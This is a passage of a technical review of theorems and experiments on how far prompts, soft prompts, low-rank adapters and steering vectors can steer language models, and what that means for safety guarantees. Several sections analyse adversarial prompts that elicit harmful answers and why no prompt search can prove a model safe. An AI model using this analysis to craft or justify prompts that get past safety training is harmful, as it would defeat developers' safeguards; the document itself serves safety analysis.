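The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. For $f(x) = x^2$ with sample points 0, 0.5 and 1 and $h = 0.2$, the estimate at $x = 0.5$ is 0.27, and the true value is 0.25.

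This formula has the same form as attention, which is also an average weighted by a softmax. Hsu and Lai therefore use one prompt vector $p_i$ for each sample point and choose it so that its value is $y_i$ and its attention score is

$$\frac{x \cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2} + \beta.$$

The missing term $-\|x\|^2/2h^2$ is the same for every $i$, so it cancels. The constant $\beta$ raises the scores of all the prompt vectors enough to make the attention from $x$ to itself negligible. If $x$ has $d$ coordinates, these requirements are $d + 2$ linear equations in the coordinates of $p_i$. They have a solution for every sample point if the relevant rows of the weight matrices are linearly independent, which is true with probability 1 for random Gaussian weights.

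The construction fits the prefix formula. The head puts almost all of its attention on the prompt, so its output is a mixture of fixed vectors whose proportions depend on the input. With enough fixed vectors, such mixtures can approximate any reasonably smooth function.

The number of prompt vectors needed depends heavily on the dimension of the inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average squared error for a Lipschitz function on a $D$-dimensional set of inputs falls as $n^{-2/(2+D)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many prompt vectors if $D = 1$ and a million times as many if $D = 10$. In both cases the bound on the size of each prompt vector also grows tenfold, so limiting the size of the vectors would restrict what this method can reach.

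Unlike these networks, deployed language models have many layers, and their prompts must work on whole sequences. The result holds "with probability 1" for weights drawn at random, but training could in principle lead to the exceptions. Some exceptions are built into real architectures. Each attention head in BERT-base has matrices of rank at most 64, so with more than 63 input coordinates the rows can't all be independent. Still, Hsu and Lai establish that a core needs no special design to be highly steerable.

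### Limits that hold for any core

The counting argument extends to trained vectors if prompts and outputs have bounded size and the outputs only need to be right to within some precision $\epsilon$. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that a transformer with bounded inputs is Lipschitz, so that two very similar prompts give nearly the same outputs. Let $r$ be the largest size of a vector, $d$ its number of coordinates and $L$ the Lipschitz constant. Prompts of $m_p$ vectors then fall into at most about $(3Lr/\epsilon)^{d m_p}$ groups with distinguishable effects. Suppose that the developer wants $k$ particular responses to $k$ inputs, each response $m$ vectors long. There are at least about $(r/3\epsilon)^{dmk}$ distinguishable lists of such responses. Targets outnumber prompts once

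$$mk > m_p\, \frac{\log(3Lr/\epsilon)}{\log(r/3\epsilon)},$$

and beyond that point the share of lists that any prompt can reach falls exponentially as $k$ grows.

If $r = 30$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $L = 10^6$, the factor on the right is about 8, so a prompt of 100 vectors can't produce most response lists with more than 800 vectors in total. The Lipschitz constant of a deep model may be far larger, but the factor depends on it only through its logarithm. Even $L = 10^{100}$ raises the factor only to about 100. So for any core, the number of pairs that a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length.

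Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for prompts of any length, and present it as a formal account of why real models get worse with long contexts. The limit seems to take effect only at lengths far too great to explain this. With $d = 768$, $r = 30$, $\epsilon = 1$ and a very favorable $L = 1$, it takes effect only beyond about $10^{1365}$ pairs, ignoring one constant the theorem leaves unspecified.

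Stricter limits hold for transformers with a single layer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions about the weights, there are two input–output pairs that no single prompt can produce, however long it is. Meyer and colleagues extended the result to several heads under weaker assumptions. In the one-head case, two inputs can end in the same token but differ earlier. The last position then has the same query for both, so the prompt contributes the same vector $c$ to both. By the prefix formula, each prompted output lies on the line from the original output to $c$. A prompt can therefore produce two chosen targets only if the lines through the original outputs and their targets meet at $c$, and two lines in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never meet.

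This is consistent with Hsu and Lai's result, because in their setup the input is itself the last token, so different inputs produce different queries. It doesn't extend directly to deep models, where later layers work on vectors that the prompt has already changed. For deep models, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues give conditions under which a prompt can at best memorize data from an invertible function, one that never maps two inputs to the same output.

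Yu and colleagues study prompts made of ordinary tokens. Some of their limits apply to any core when the prompt's length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the answers. For certain sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers to a given accuracy with such prompts. If the answers have a bounded length, some core can produce every set, but its designer has to know the queries in advance.

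They also prove results about prompts that are much shorter or much longer than the answer. If the answer is far longer than the prompt, adding the prompt barely changes the average loss (negative log-probability) per token. A short prompt can still make a long harmful answer far more likely, because the change can be concentrated in the first few tokens. Suppose a model would readily continue a harmful 1,000-token answer once it had begun, but without the prompt the first ten tokens each have a log-probability of −5. A prompt that makes those ten tokens nearly certain changes the average loss by only 0.05 per token, but it makes the whole answer $e^{50}$ times as likely, a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The theorem allows this because it measures the loss on each later token given the earlier tokens of the same answer.

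At the other extreme, every transformer has a prompt length beyond which a prompt that elicits a certain answer to one query elicits it almost as strongly for every query with the same length and last token. Extreme spillover can therefore occur even when the trainable part contains no weights. That prompt length depends on the core, and the theorem doesn't give it for any model in use.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

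Pretraining also limits what prompts can do. Genewein and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about the task. If $P(\tau)$ is the pretraining distribution over tasks $\tau$, Bayes' rule makes $P(\tau \mid s)$ after a prompt $s$ proportional to $P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$, and an ideal predictor averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each by $P(\tau \mid s)$. A prompt made of ordinary tokens can only shift these task weights.

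This explains why six ordinary tokens fell short in their coin-flip test. An ideal predictor that has seen coins with every bias equally often, and then sees three tails, puts the chance of heads at 1/5, which is correct for the target coin. But three flips are little evidence, so if the next flip is heads, its estimate rises to 1/3, while an optimal predictor for the target coin would stay at 1/5. With a longer prompt, each new flip changes the estimate less. The trained vectors avoided the problem, apparently by putting the network into a state that no sequence of six tokens can produce.

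The framework rules out two sorts of target, at least for ideal predictors and ordinary tokens:

- Mixtures of separate tasks are often unreachable. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the evidence for a bias $\theta$ is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, which has a single peak at $k/n$. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, the updated weights also have a single peak, so no prompt of ordinary tokens can produce the two-coin target of 20% or 80%. Exceptions exist. If the pretraining coins had biases of only 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equally many heads and tails would keep both alive.
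- A task with zero probability in pretraining stays at zero, since no evidence can raise it. The task must also differ in substance from the tasks that did occur. A coin bias that happened never to come up in training wouldn't count.

A rule of the second sort is attractive for safety, because ordinary prompts could not elicit a behavior that was truly absent from pretraining. But it is hard to tell which behaviors are new to a large model, because, as Genewein and colleagues note, its pretraining distribution is known only implicitly and it can carry out sophisticated algorithms. They also analyze an idealized predictor whose pretraining covers every computable process. For any computable target, some prompt brings this predictor close to it, though the prompt may have to be very long. The Bayesian limits therefore rule out less as pretraining gets broader, and a language model's pretraining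 is very broad.

The theory doesn't cover soft prompts, because their trained vectors aren't possible data, so its limits might not apply to them. Genewein and colleagues leave how far soft prompts can go as an open question. Soft prompts also failed to reach the two-coin target, but this doesn't prove that none can, since gradient descent can miss a prompt that works. The architecture also matters. Unlike the untrained transformer, an untrained LSTM (an older type of network without attention) barely responded to soft prompts.

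### What a guarantee for the deployed core would need

Let $\theta$ be the deployed weights, $A$ the set of admissible prompts, $Q$ the set of possible queries and $B$ the set of unwanted responses. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{response} \in B \;\big|\; \theta, P, x\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } P \in A \text{ and every } x \in Q.$$

The theorems about some core and any core do not determine whether a particular core satisfies the guarantee. For example, a model that outputs the same refusal whatever it receives satisfies it. The lookup core from Petrov and colleagues violates it, because a single vector can steer that core to any table, including a harmful one. The universality theorems for some core only assert that steerable cores exist, so they are true whichever of these two models a developer has deployed. The limits for any core apply to both.

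The any-core limits put most behaviors out of reach, but this may offer little reassurance about attacks, because a behavior here is a full list of responses and nearly all possible lists are gibberish. An attacker usually wants one bad answer to one question and doesn't care how the prompt changes the other answers. Prompts that can reach only a $10^{-1000}$ share of the lists may well reach one that contains that answer. The random-core theorem comes closer to a claim about a given model, but it suggests that prompts can steer the model, and it covers only a one-layer network.

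A developer can refute the guarantee by finding a single prompt that produces the behavior, and adversarial prompts have done this for many behaviors in safety-trained models. Other work measures the reach of prompts on the model itself. For example, Yu and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Bhargava and coauthors that uses control theory to examine whether prompts of at most $k$ tokens can push a model's output distribution toward a chosen one. Such a search can show that a response is reachable, but failing to find a prompt doesn't show that none exists.

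Proving that no prompt exists is harder. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a given transformer has a prompt of polynomial length that solves a given task is NP-complete, even if the task has only one query and one answer. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one or rules one out. The safety guarantee requires showing that no such prompt exists, and no short proof of this is known in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can decide the question for every transformer. However, the proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so a particular trained model might be easier to analyze.

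Testing every prompt is infeasible even for short prompts. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. For trained vectors of bounded size, the Lipschitz argument reduces the infinite set to a finite grid, because if the grid is fine enough, any prompt between its points differs only slightly in effect from a nearby grid point. Testing every grid point could in principle prove the guarantee for a specific core and query. But with the illustrative numbers above ($r = 30$, $\epsilon = 1$, $L = 10^6$) and a width of 768, the grid for a single prompt vector has about $10^{6109}$ points.

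A theorem from Yu and colleagues comes close to what a developer would want, because it holds for any core and for all prompts up to a given length at once. If the developer tests on enough random queries, every such prompt's success rate on those queries is close to its rate on the whole distribution they came from. For prompts of up to 20 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, about 176,000 queries suffice for 95% confidence. The developer can then estimate any prompt's average success rate from a sample of queries, but would still have to find the worst prompt on the test set, which is the search problem again.

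## Low-rank adapters and other small sets of trainable weights

Prompts and prefixes don't change the weight matrices, so within one layer they can't change which content tokens a head prefers. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) does change the matrices, but its rank limits how. A rank-8 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix can change that layer's output in only 8 of 4,096 dimensions. Developers usually put adapters on many layers, though, and Zeng and Lee (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the ranks add up across layers. With enough total rank, adapters and trained biases can completely replace the core's behavior while its weight matrices stay frozen.

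### Ranks add up across layers

The simplest case is a core whose $L$ layers only multiply by matrices, so that it computes $W_L \cdots W_1 x$. The target is a single matrix $\overline W$, and the gap between the two is $E = \overline W - W_L \cdots W_1$. The singular values of a matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. If every layer gets an adapter $\Delta_l$ of rank at most $R$, the smallest achievable error is

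$$\min_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_L}\big\| (W_L+\Delta_L)\cdots(W_1+\Delta_1) - \overline W \big\| = \sigma_{RL+1}(E).$$

The norm here is the largest error in the output for any input of length 1, so this is a worst-case measure.

Suppose the core has 4 layers and the gap has rank 8, with singular values 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Without adapters, the error is 10. A rank-1 adapter on one layer can at best reduce it to 6. Rank-1 adapters on all four layers can remove the four largest singular values, reducing the error to 2. Rank-2 adapters on all four layers have a total rank of 8 and can match the target exactly.

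Two layers are enough to see why this works. Multiplying out gives

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1) - W_2W_1 = W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2(W_1+\Delta_1).$$

Each term on the right has one adapter as a factor, so its rank is at most $R$, and the whole change has rank at most $2R$, or $RL$ with $L$ layers. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation to $E$ of rank at most $RL$ has error $\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$, so no adapters can do better. With two layers, splitting the best approximation into $E_1$ and $E_2$, each of rank at most $R$, and solving for the adapters gives $\Delta_1 = W_2^{-1}E_1$ and $\Delta_2 = E_2(W_1+\Delta_1)^{-1}$, which reach this error.

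These inverses must exist, so Zeng and Lee assume that the core's matrices are invertible, along with certain sums of their product and parts of the gap. They prove that matrices with independent random entries from any continuous distribution satisfy the assumption with probability 1. The lower limit on the error holds for any linear core, and adapters can therefore attain it for almost all of them. Trained weights might not satisfy the assumption. If a matrix is nearly singular, its inverse is very large, so the adapters might need very large entries.

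### Writing a new network over a frozen one

The result for fully connected ReLU networks handles the nonlinearity by training the biases as well as the adapters. If the inputs come from a bounded set, a large enough bias keeps a unit's argument positive for every input, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged. With such biases in all layers but the last, the core behaves like a linear network, and the adapters can make the product of its weight matrices equal the target's matrix. The last layer's bias cancels the constants that the earlier biases add and supplies the target's own bias.

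For example, a core with one unit per layer might compute $\text{ReLU}(3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x))$ when the target is $\text{ReLU}(1-5x)$ for $x$ between −10 and 10. Adding a bias of 100 to the inner unit makes it output $2x+100$ on the whole range. Changing the 3 to −2.5 and adding an outer bias of 251 then makes the input to the outer ReLU $-5x-250+251 = 1-5x$, which matches the target exactly on this range. (With one unit per layer, any change to a weight is a rank-1 change, so the example only illustrates what the biases do.) The match can fail outside the range. At $x=-60$ the inner unit outputs 0, so the adapted network returns 251 where the target returns 301.

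If the target has several layers, the proof assigns each one its own group of consecutive core layers. With a core of depth $L$ and a target of depth $\overline L$, each group has $M = \lfloor L/\overline L\rfloor$ layers. At width $D$, adapters of rank $D/M$ are then enough to match the target exactly, with probability 1 for random weights. A lower rank is enough if the difference between the core and the target has low rank. If the difference is small but has full rank, an exact match still needs adapters of rank $D/M$, though lower-rank adapters leave only a small error.

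Zeng and Lee tested this with networks of width 16, using a four-layer core and a two-layer target, for which the formula gives rank 8. The error fell to almost zero at that rank. At small ranks, ordinary gradient training did better than their construction, so the ReLU threshold is sufficient but not always necessary, while the formula for linear networks is exact.

The theorem implies that freezing the core does very little to protect the model's behavior. The construction works on a core with random weights and preserves nothing the core originally computed. The theorem shows that good settings exist but not that training would find them, which is also true of the universality theorems for prompts, but it doesn't need a specially built core as they do.

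The location of the trainable weights can matter more than their number. Zeng and Lee compare adapters with the common practice of freezing the early layers and retraining the rest. With random weights, a network whose first layer stays frozen can't match even a one-layer target, however the later layers are trained, because some inputs make every unit in the first layer output zero. The later layers receive the same vector for all of these inputs, so they can't produce different outputs where the target does. At width 16 with four layers, 512 adapter weights plus 64 biases can match any one-layer target, while retraining the 768 weights of the last three layers can't.

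### The transformer version

A bias can't cancel the nonlinearity of a softmax, so for transformers the proof makes the adapted model agree with the target at each nonlinear step. Between these steps, weight matrices are multiplied in pairs: the key matrix with the query matrix in the attention score, and the value matrix with the matrix that writes the head's output. Each pair acts like a two-layer linear network, so adapters of rank $R$ on both matrices can change their product by a matrix of rank $2R$. If the embedding size is $D$, adapters of rank $D/2$ are therefore enough to turn a core into any target of the same depth and width.

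Almost all the adapters are on the attention matrices. Nearly all the feed-forward matrices stay frozen, but the feed-forward biases are trained. If a frozen feed-forward matrix $W$ differs from the target's $\overline W$, the block outputs the target's vectors multiplied by $W\overline W^{-1}$, and the next block's attention adapters undo the multiplication, so freezing the feed-forward weights doesn't protect any of the model's behavior in this setting.

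The result assumes:

- the relevant matrices are invertible, which holds with probability 1 for random weights;
- every matrix, including those inside each head, is $D \times D$;
- training can change the biases in the feed-forward layers;
- the transformer has no residual connections.

Unlike the ReLU result, the theorem holds for every input. It applies to almost any core, but only in a simplified architecture. Heads in deployed transformers usually have much narrower matrices, and deployed transformers also have residual connections, which Zeng and Lee dropped to make the analysis feasible. Their result doesn't settle what adapters can do when those connections are present.

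### How these ranks compare with practice

The $2Dr$ numbers in a rank-$r$ adapter are a share $2r/D$ of a $D \times D$ matrix. At width 4096 this gives:

| Rank | Numbers per matrix | Share of the full matrix | Fewest merged updates to reach full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 4,096 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% | 512 |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 256 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 64 |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% | 2 |

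The transformer theorem requires rank 2,048. At that rank, the adapter has as many weights as the matrix it modifies, so using it doesn't reduce the number of weights to train.

The parameter count for fully connected networks is similar. The adapters have $2RDL$ parameters. At $R = D/M$, that is about $2D^2\overline L$, or twice the number of weights in the target. With a 32-layer core of width 4096 and a two-layer target, rank 256 is enough. The adapters then have about 67 million parameters, compared with 34 million in the target and 537 million in the core. Zeng and Lee take the factor of two to mean that LoRA uses its parameters almost as efficiently as possible. It also means that the adapters have enough parameters to store the whole target, so the theorem doesn't show that a small update can produce a large new skill.

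Rank limits which functions an adapter can reach, and at the ranks people usually train, neither theorem guarantees an exact match with an arbitrary target. For rank 16 at width 4096, the fully connected construction needs 256 core layers for every target layer, far more than any ordinary language model has. In the transformer, two rank-16 adapters change the product of a matrix pair by a matrix of rank at most 32, so they can't turn it into an arbitrary 4096 × 4096 matrix.

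This limit is only weak evidence of safety, though. The theorems cover what is needed to copy an arbitrary model on all inputs, but an unwanted change in behavior requires far less. Adding a single output bias can change answers without changing any weight matrix. The experiments below show that training tiny parts of large models can also change their behavior.

### Merged updates accumulate

A cap on the rank of each update doesn't cap the total. Developers can merge each trained adapter into the frozen matrix and start a new one on top. *PeriodicLoRA* (2024) divides training into $T$ stages that each end with such a merge, which gives

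$$W_T = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_TA_T.$$

After $T$ merged updates of rank $r$, the total change can have rank up to $Tr$, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, rank-8 updates can reach full rank after 512 merges, or about 17 months at one merge a day. By then, the updates would have used about 33.6 million trained parameters for each matrix, twice as many as the matrix contains.

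Researchers developed merging to escape the rank limit. *ReLoRA* (2023) restarts the adapter at intervals so that low-rank steps can train a high-rank network. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) explains that this works on the idea that training seems to be low-rank over short stretches, even when the change over a whole run is not. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) trains on a sequence of separate tasks and merges a rank-$r$ adapter once at each task boundary, so after $t$ tasks the total change can have rank $tr$.

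The total rank may grow more slowly than this maximum. If a second rank-1 update points in the same direction as the first, their sum still has rank 1. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work that criticizes merging and restarting because successive adapters can overlap in this way. One cause is that the optimizer bases each step partly on earlier gradients, so it tends to push a new adapter in the same direction as the last. To prevent this, *AROMA* (2025), which merges rank-1 updates one after another, randomly discards 99.9% of the optimizer's memory after each merge. According to *Sparse Spectral Training and Inference on Euclidean and Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (2024), each round of merging also learns only a small subset of the singular values, which keeps the method from matching full-rank training. *ReLoRA* needs a short period of full-rank training first when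 it starts from random weights.

These obstacles probably matter less for a released model that receives one update after another, because its core has already had full-rank training, its updates often concern different topics, and each update starts with a new optimizer that carries over no earlier gradients. The total rank could therefore come fairly close to the maximum, though none of these papers measures it for a deployed model. Rank also doesn't determine the size of the effect, since a single rank-1 merge can change behavior a lot and a matrix can change only slightly in all 4,096 directions.

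After a merge, the core is no longer really frozen, because the next update treats $W_1$ as fixed and $W_1$ is not the matrix the developers originally evaluated. Keeping the adapters separate preserves $W_0$ and makes individual adapters easier to remove, though a model with 512 active adapters computes the same function as the merged model. To limit the total change, a developer would have to store $W_0$ and check the singular values of $W_t - W_0$ after each update.

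### Normalization layers, biases and embeddings

Some methods train even fewer weights than an adapter has. Normalization layers rescale the vector that passes through them, then multiply each coordinate by one trained number and add another. At width 4096, that is 8,192 trained numbers per layer. According to Zeng and Lee, Giannou and coauthors showed in 2023 that training only these layers can make a random ReLU network match any target network that is smaller by a factor proportional to the width. Counting parameters suggests about the same factor, because a layer has $D^2$ weights but only about $2D$ normalization numbers. To match a target with a million weights at this width, the core would need billions of weights. Like the adapter theorems, the result applies to almost any core of a simple type.

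The BitFit method trains only a model's existing bias terms. According to *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), BitFit has often matched full fine-tuning on language tasks but has sometimes done worse on tasks that require a lot of generalization.

The smallest change on the input side is to add the same vector to the embedding of every input token. *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations* (Tavares, Semedo et al., 2025) trains this vector in a method called TinyTE. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 trainable weights. It raised the ROUGE-L score on news summaries from 22.5 to 36.2, against 39.0 for a low-rank adapter with 23 million weights. On Czech–English translation, it raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 19.7 to 27.3, against 27.7 for the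 adapter. A one-token soft prompt of the same size scored lower on summaries (33.8) but higher on translation (29.2).

A soft prompt adds new positions, while this method alters every existing one. Using the notation for attention scores, with $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ and leaving out normalization, the first layer's score for tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(x_i+b)^\top H(x_j+b) = x_i^\top Hx_j + b^\top Hx_j + x_i^\top Hb + b^\top Hb.$$

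The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $b^\top Hx_j$ raises or lowers the attention to each token $j$ by an amount that depends on that token. Unlike a prefix, one vector can therefore change which tokens the first layer attends to most.

Tavares and colleagues note that setting $b = 0$ restores the original model, so with perfect optimization the method can't do worse than the original on the score being maximized. This guarantee doesn't cover other tasks, and the shift applies to every token of every input, including off-target inputs. In one variant, a learned function chooses how many coordinates of $b$ to apply based only on input length, so an off-target question gets the same shift as an on-target question of the same length. They added this function because shifting many coordinates tended to hurt performance on longer inputs.

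A single shift can also work for several tasks. With one vector trained on five language-understanding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.1%, compared with 77.8% without it and 83.9% with a separate vector for each task. The same shift in the embeddings changes behavior differently across inputs because the frozen layers' response to it depends on the input.

### Steering vectors

Training can also be limited to steering vectors, which are added to the model's internal state after a layer, at every token position, while all the model's weights stay frozen. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one such vector per layer with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions and training makes the correct ones more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this comes to 131,072 trained numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

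The experiments covered four models and two sets of math problems, GSM8K (word problems) and the harder MATH. The steering vectors scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above full fine-tuning, depending on the model and problem set. The instruction-tuned Llama model rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K, matching full fine-tuning. Where steering fell short, rank-4 adapters narrowed most of the gaps but usually remained 1 to 3 points behind full fine-tuning. The largest gains are hard to interpret because a solution earned a reward only if its final answer was in a particular box format. The base Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K, but some of that rise probably came from learning the format.

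A follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a single vector at a single layer. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with answers sampled at random from the model's distribution:

| Trainable part | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
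| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In both models, training one vector produced almost 90% of the gain from training all the weights. The Qwen vector has 3,584 numbers. The untrained models scored 24.8 and 21.5 when they always chose the most likely token, so some of the gain came from making the output less random. Measured from those scores, one vector still produced most of the Qwen gain and about two thirds of the Llama gain.

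Adding a vector $s$ to the final state $h$ in the last layer adds $w_i \cdot s$ to the logit of each token $i$, if we ignore the final normalization. Here $w_i$ is the token's unembedding vector. The added vector therefore acts as a set of output biases, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mainly made the answer more likely to start with the word "To". When Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues appended "To" to the prompt of the model without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This fits the view that the training elicited a skill the model already had.

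In the Llama model, the last-layer vector made answers more likely to start with "Step". When the model always chose the most likely token, appending that word to the prompt worked better than the vector. The paper's suggested explanation is that the vector isn't specific to one position, so it also disturbs the later steps of the solution. If so, this is spillover within a single answer, because the vector helped at the first token but kept acting after it.

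Vectors trained at earlier layers have a less direct effect. The change they make starts out almost uniform across inputs, but its direction shifts as it passes through the layers and becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training finds at later layers. A vector at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through the feed-forward part and barely used attention. The best vectors are in the middle layers, and Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues haven't fully worked out how these produce their gains.

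A trained vector may stop working if the developer replaces the core. The same team moved sets of vectors between related models. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse than it was without any. A small update that tested well on one core therefore needs to be tested again on a new one, even within the same model family.

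### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme results come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. An ordinary rank-1 adapter still needs about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because its size depends on the width and the number of matrices. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks this link. For each frozen matrix $W$ it takes the two strongest directions, given by thin matrices $U$ and $V$ and singular values $\Sigma$, and computes

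$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many matrices can share the same $v$, so there can be as few as one trainable number in total.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on difficult math problems and tested it on six math benchmarks:

| Trained numbers | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from full fine-tuning |
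|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The headline result, on GSM8K alone, is harder to assess because the paper reports two baselines for the same untrained model. In the text, accuracy rises from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. The results table instead lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure taken from another group's evaluation, and the smaller 3B model at 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, the 13 numbers added about 3 points instead of 15. The averages in the table above start from the higher baseline and still show a large gain, mostly on the harder benchmarks.

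The results also depend on the model and the training method. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 trainable parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store many irrelevant details of the solutions it copies. In reinforcement learning, each graded attempt provides at most one bit of useful information, which is whether the attempt was correct. Llama models improved less than Qwen models, and hardly at all with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also think the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

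In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that a handful of parameters might be enough to train a trillion-parameter model for many tasks. Nobody has tested that, and all their benchmarks are in math. If the trend holds, a limit on the number of trained parameters will confine behavior less and less as models grow.

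The size of a TinyLoRA update depends on whether one counts the numbers stored or the weights changed. The update file contains 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, but applying it changes nearly every entry of each matrix it modifies.

A tiny update does provide one guarantee. An update of 26 bytes has 208 bits, so training can choose among at most $2^{208}$ models, about $4 \times 10^{62}$. With so few candidates, good performance on many training problems is unlikely to be luck. If a training set has $n$ independent problems and there are $N$ candidates fixed in advance, a textbook bound holds with 95% confidence for all candidates at once:

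$$\text{accuracy on new problems} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on training problems} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For $N = 2^{208}$ and the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, the last term of the bound is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million numbers of 16 bits each, that term is far above 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive more refined bounds of this kind.

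But this bound applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. A developer who trains 13 parameters on math problems can be fairly confident about the model's average accuracy on similar problems. The bound doesn't cover medical or legal questions, and math benchmarks wouldn't detect the broad misalignment that small adapters can cause.

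## Why an update fitted to a few inputs alters others

Training fits a model to particular examples, but the parameters it changes also help compute the answers to other inputs. For small updates, a linear approximation predicts how much those other answers change. The prediction depends on which parameters training is allowed to change, so it shows how freezing the rest affects spillover to other inputs.

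### How fitting one input moves another

Suppose a model returns a single number $f(x)$, such as the logit of one token. Let $g_P(x)$ be the vector of derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to the trainable parameters $P$, evaluated before the update. If training changes these parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, the output at $x$ changes by about $g_P(x)\cdot\Delta$.

A gradient step on a training input $x'$ moves the parameters along $g_P(x')$, so it changes the output at $x$ in proportion to

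$$k_P(x,x') = g_P(x)\cdot g_P(x').$$

This is the tangent kernel over $P$. If it is zero, a small step on $x'$ leaves the output at $x$ alone.

Now suppose the developer has a set $S$ of $m$ training inputs and wants their outputs to change by amounts $r = (r_1,\dots,r_m)$. Every gradient step adds multiples of the training gradients, so the total movement is $\Delta = \sum_j c_j\, g_P(x_j)$ for some coefficients $c_j$. To fit input $x_i$, the coefficients must satisfy $\sum_j k_P(x_i,x_j)\,c_j = r_i$, which in matrix form is $k_P(S,S)\,c = r$. Solving for $c$ gives the change at any other input:

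$$\text{change at } x = k_P(x,S)\; k_P(S,S)^{-1}\, r$$

Here $k_P(x,S)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $k_P(S,S)$ is the $m \times m$ table of kernel values among the training inputs. The formula is exact if the output is linear in the trainable parameters and gradient descent on the squared error runs until it fits the training data exactly. The table must be invertible, which requires at least as many trainable parameters as training inputs. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for fine-tuning, with a term $\sigma I$ added to the table to represent training that stops short of an exact fit.

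With a single training input $x_1$, the change at $x$ is $r$ times the ratio $k_P(x,x_1)/k_P(x_1,x_1)$. Each kernel value is a sum with one term per trainable parameter, so freezing a parameter removes its term. The terms in the denominator are squares, so removing some cannot increase it. The terms in the numerator can have either sign, so removing some may move it toward or away from zero. Freezing weights can therefore lower or raise the ratio.

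Freezing guarantees zero change at $x$ for every $r$ only if $k_P(x,S)$ is zero. With several training inputs, the terms can also cancel for a particular $r$, but a developer can't count on that. Reducing the number of trainable parameters doesn't make the kernel zero. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse edits to stored facts: two edits can each change few coordinates and still change mostly the same ones.

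### A model with two weights

A simple example is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose derivatives with respect to the weights are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose a developer trains on the input $(1,1)$ to change its output by $r$. Gradient descent raises each weight by $r/2$ if both are free, but if $w_2$ is frozen, it has to raise $w_1$ by the full $r$.

| Input | Change with both weights free | Change with $w_2$ frozen |
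|---|---|---|
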